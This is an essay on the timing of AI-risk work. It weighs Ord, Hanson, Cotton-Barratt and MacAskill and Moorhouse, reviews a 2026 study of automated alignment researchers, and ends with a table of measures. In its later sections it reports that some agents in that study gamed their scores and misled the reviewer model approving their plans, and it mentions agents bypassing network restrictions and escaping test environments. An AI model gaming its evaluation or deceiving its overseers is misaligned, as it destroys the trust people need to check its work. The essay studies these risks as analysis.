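The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that people can better judge what will help against a danger when it is near. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then find that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought that specific research done early could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

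Other work loses value if people put it off. If a field is working on the wrong problem, finding out ten years sooner saves ten years of effort. A researcher who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and an organisation that improves its management early benefits for longer. The effects of recruiting and fundraising can also compound. Suppose an hour of recruiting adds an hour of work a year to a field, and that amount grows by 20% a year as recruits bring in others. It reaches 1.4 hours a year after two years, 9 after 12 years and about 95 after 25 years. Recruiting is therefore most valuable if dangerous AI comes late, although the growth stops once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Ord thought that work on a field's growth or direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early.

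Some research also has to happen in sequence. A programme with six stages of two years each takes twelve years, and a huge budget in the last two years can't make up for doing nothing in the first ten. Nobody knows how many stages alignment research has. Ord was least certain about sequence as a reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

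In 2014 Ord recommended concentrating on direction, training and growth for about a decade, and on specific research in the decades after that. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. That decade is over, and 2040 is now 14 years away instead of 26, so his schedule favours specific research much more than it did then. Even in 2014 he made exceptions for early research that could show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing.

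In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He wants people to hedge against early arrival, but also to allow for a world that may look very different by 2035, with different leading companies, a different American government and perhaps a Chinese lead in chips. He therefore recommends being less keen on measures tailored to today and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. He now thinks this was a mistake, because he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five.

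### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, thinks most of this work is premature, including the recruiting and training Ord favours. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that people will know more later and that resources they save now will buy more then, so anyone who wants to spend them early needs a special reason. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said that founding a field to study nuclear war then would have been crazy, because people should build a field only just before they need it.

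Hanson accepts one exception. If AI could arrive fully formed at any time, with a one in 200 chance each year, people would have to prepare at once. He thinks this is unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. He expects problems to appear in concrete form before it is too late, and thinks that people who usefully anticipate problems usually start from concrete designs.

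Hanson's argument depends heavily on dates. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several. His test for when to start building a field is whether the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it. According to Forethought, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. By that test, starting such a field a century early would be a mistake, but starting it a decade early would be about right. Someone who accepts Ord's median of 2038 should therefore be building the field now. The demand for concrete designs is also much less persuasive now, because researchers can study agents that have already broken into a company's computers.

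The argument for saving resources applies better to money than to researchers' time. A researcher who skips a year of safety work can't do two years' work in the next one. Saved money can also be lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues in its subtitle that "we should probably be spending more now". One of the two philanthropic funders it mentions as examples, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

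Hanson also worries that years of public alarm will teach people to ignore warnings by the time the danger is acute, and Ord has the same worry about a long wait. This worry is a good reason to be careful about predicting dates in public, but it hardly counts against testing models or training researchers.

In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) tried again to explain his position. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, an online post about the essay, quotes his view that people have often had similar fears about immigrants, or about young people who question tradition. He suggests that people are largely worried about big long-term change in general. That may be true of worries about what future societies will value, but it seems much less true of worries about an agent that bypasses its operator's network restrictions.

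### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that even if AI will probably come late, it may be wrong to concentrate on that case, because far fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes early. Only people working now can help in the early case, while later researchers can also help in the late one.

His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand. Each doubling of total effort then adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. These are logarithmic returns. The value of one more year of work on a scenario is then proportional to

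*p* × *n* ÷ *r*

where *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant present work on it will prove, and *r* is the total relevant work other people will have done before they need a solution.

Suppose AI has a 0.3 chance of arriving early, after 100 researcher-years of other work, and a 0.7 chance of arriving late, after 10,000. If present work is equally relevant to both cases, an extra researcher-year is worth 0.3 ÷ 100 = 0.003 in the early case and 0.7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00007 in the late one. It is worth about 43 times as much in the early case, even though late arrival is more than twice as likely.

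This calculation assumes that the two problems are equally hard, that extra work now doesn't change how much other people do, and that work on one case is useless in the other. Doubts about relevance can change the answer a great deal:

| Relevance of early-case work, compared with late-case work | Value of an early-case year, compared with a late-case year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 64 times |
| Equal | 43 times |
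| One-half | 21 times |
| One-tenth | 4.3 times |
| One forty-third | Equal |
| One-hundredth | 0.43 times |

Given nearsightedness, work on the early case should be more relevant than work on the later one, since people can see more of what they are preparing for. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated the ratio of early to later relevance at between 0.5 and 3. It could be far lower if people working on the early case bet on one design and developers used another. The early case's advantage also depends on how relevant other people's work is. If only a tenth of those 10,000 researcher-years turns out to be useful, the advantage falls from 43 times to 4.3.

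The result is less sensitive to the probability of early arrival than one might expect. With the other numbers unchanged, that probability would have to fall to about 1% for the two cases to be equal.

The assumption about returns is easier to dispute. If the chance of success rose with the square root of effort, a year of work on the early case would be worth only 4.3 times as much as a year on the late case. If solving the problem took at least 1,000 researcher-years, adding one year to 100 would be worth nothing. The advantage of working on the early case also shrinks as more people do so, and it would disappear once other work on that case reached about 4,300 researcher-years. The model supports moving some effort towards early arrival, but it doesn't justify ignoring late arrival.

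Using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt found that work on the early case, which he defined as AI within 20 years, is worth about three times as much as work on the late case. But the individual estimates varied widely. With the lowest figure for every input, work on the early case is worth about an eighth as much as work on the late case, and with the highest figures it is worth about 150 times as much. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later and the total grows exponentially, work on the late case is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early case. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

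Ord also suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrival because they don't want to look foolish. If something has a 1% chance of happening soon, someone who prepares for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, even if the preparation was sensible. In 2026 he thought that people who already specialise in AI risk were hedging strongly against early arrival, and might be betting on it, while governments and universities were doing too little.

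A commenter on *Broad Timelines* added that work aimed at early arrival usually carries over well to later arrival, and that the reverse is less true. In the worked example, carryover hardly changes the value of work aimed at early arrival, since nearly all of that value comes from early arrival anyway. It matters much more for work aimed at later arrival. If that work is even a tenth as relevant to early arrival as work designed for it, about four-fifths of its value comes from the chance that AI arrives early.

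### What people can leave to later AI

Nearsightedness also supports a more recent argument for waiting. If AI will soon do in a week what takes human researchers ten years, much of their current work will make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra human effort to find drugs now helps only the patients who need one before then. Some people go further and would leave everything except alignment to later AI. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve them.

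However, some problems arrive before AI can help solve them. AI may become good enough to disrupt public debate before it is good enough to advise governments on how to respond. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes sooner than a takeover by AI alone, since AI can take over more easily with help from people who already have power.

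In other cases the problem comes late but the chance to deal with it ends early. Norms that countries are now setting for autonomous weapons may affect how many countries build drone armies later. The last major treaty on outer space has stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent advice might not speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins may remain in charge throughout it.

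A bargain may also be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of reaching superintelligence first, and each values half of the resulting power and wealth 90% as much as all of it. If all of it is worth 1, a reliable promise to share is worth 0.9 to each country, while a race for everything is worth 0.5. Once one country has won, sharing would leave it with 0.9 instead of 1. The winner would then have a reason to break the promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard. Work on verifying them would also have to be done before anyone wins.

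Machine-learning researchers will lose bargaining power in a similar way. They can refuse to work for companies that behave recklessly, but refusing will matter little once AI does their jobs. People can also make later AI useful sooner, by collecting data for the tasks they want it to do or by changing rules that keep officials in sensitive posts from using the best models. They also need to decide how an AI should behave when its instructions conflict, for instance if a president orders something that may violate the constitution.

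MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave work on nanotechnology and ways of altering human preferences until later, because these will probably arrive late in an explosion. They would still want a few people to understand these technologies.

Premise 5 is a serious objection to setting precedents now, because a bad norm that lasts sixty years is worse than one that lasts five. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary norms, or norms that take effect only after an agreed event, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. A conditional rule does little harm if the event never happens. But Anthropic had trouble recognising that its own research had sped up, which suggests that governments should also agree beforehand on who decides whether the event has occurred.

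### Whether AI can already do alignment research

People can't leave alignment itself to an aligned superintelligence, because they would have to solve it before building one. They might still give parts of the work to today's AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study largely from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten failures that have good tests. These included deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and obeying a disguised harmful request.

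For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and wrote up a proposed training method before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small, freely available model for about 30 minutes on one chip. Agents could see how the others' methods had scored, but they weren't allowed to use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

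Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements across the tests, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. Methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were rejected.

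For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and improved behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests. The agents' success therefore depended on people having built several good tests for each failure.

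Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team of five cost around $130 for that time, excluding the cost of training chips. That is less than the $150 one human researcher received for an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

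Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans in several ways. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The best of so many attempts also benefits from luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about three points, the highest score would probably be about eight points too high. The test the agents never saw is better evidence that the methods worked at all, but it doesn't show that a human researcher would have done worse with as many attempts.

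A smaller experiment was closer to how companies might use automated researchers. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, using training data it had created. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model thus improved a stronger one, which counts against Noah Smith's objection that an AI able to solve alignment would already be superintelligent. However, the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

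### Trusting the AI that does the work

All of this applies to failures people can measure, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement may not notice its mistakes. Such work includes finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, and supervising AI on tasks that people can't check. These may also be the problems that matter most with very capable systems.

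Small errors could add up. If the case for releasing a system rests on 50 separate results, each with a 2% chance of an unnoticed flaw, the chance that all 50 are sound is 36%. This assumes the flaws are independent. If one misaligned AI produced all the results, it might deliberately put the same flaw into many of them.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The reviewer and the agents were all Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have missed cheating that a different model or a person would have noticed. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

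They also expect some failures to be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Others might appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their gains would survive long further training on other tasks.

Automated research changes which human work is worth doing now. People have less reason to design another fix for a failure that already has several good tests, because AI may soon take over that work. Building tests for failures nobody can yet measure has become more valuable, because automated researchers can't make reliable progress without them, and so has developing independent ways to check what those researchers produce.

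### Sorting present measures

The table sorts measures by how much value they would lose if progress were gradual, if developers changed how they build AI, or if dangerous systems took another twenty years to arrive. Measures that would lose the least come first. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Needs a jump | Needs present technology | Needs early arrival | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
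| Incident reports and independent inspectors at AI companies | Low | Low | Low | Now |
| Government staff who can test and use AI | Low | Low | Low | Now |
| Training researchers and officials | Low | Low | Low, as it takes years to pay off | Now |
| Agreements on sharing power and controlling the strongest systems | Medium | Low | Low | Before anyone has a clear lead |
| Tests for failures nobody can yet measure, and checks on automated research | Low | Medium | Medium | Now |
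| Laws that take effect after an agreed event | Medium | Medium | Medium | Draft now and revise regularly |
| Alignment theory for much stronger systems | High | Low | Low, as it may need many stages | Now, on a modest scale |
| Secure environments for testing today's agents | Low | High | High | Now, because agents already escape |
| Rules based on training computation | Low | High | High | Keep, but update often |
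| Fixes for well-understood failures in today's models | Low | High | High | Now, increasingly with automated researchers |
| Detailed rules for nanotechnology or altering human preferences | Medium | High | High | Later, apart from training a few experts |

Alignment theory is the only measure on the list whose value depends heavily on a sudden jump, so very little comes off the list if we stop expecting one. Several measures near the bottom are still urgent. For example, a secure test environment built for today's agents may be useless in ten years, but companies need one this year, and it would matter a great deal if dangerous systems came early.

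Alignment theory is the hardest work to schedule. It would matter most if a sudden jump left people no weaker systems to learn from. If the work has many stages, it also couldn't be rushed at the end, which is a reason to start now. Automated researchers might shorten those stages, which is a reason to wait. But somebody would have to judge whether the automated researchers' theories were right, and people who stop working on the subject now may not be able to do that later.
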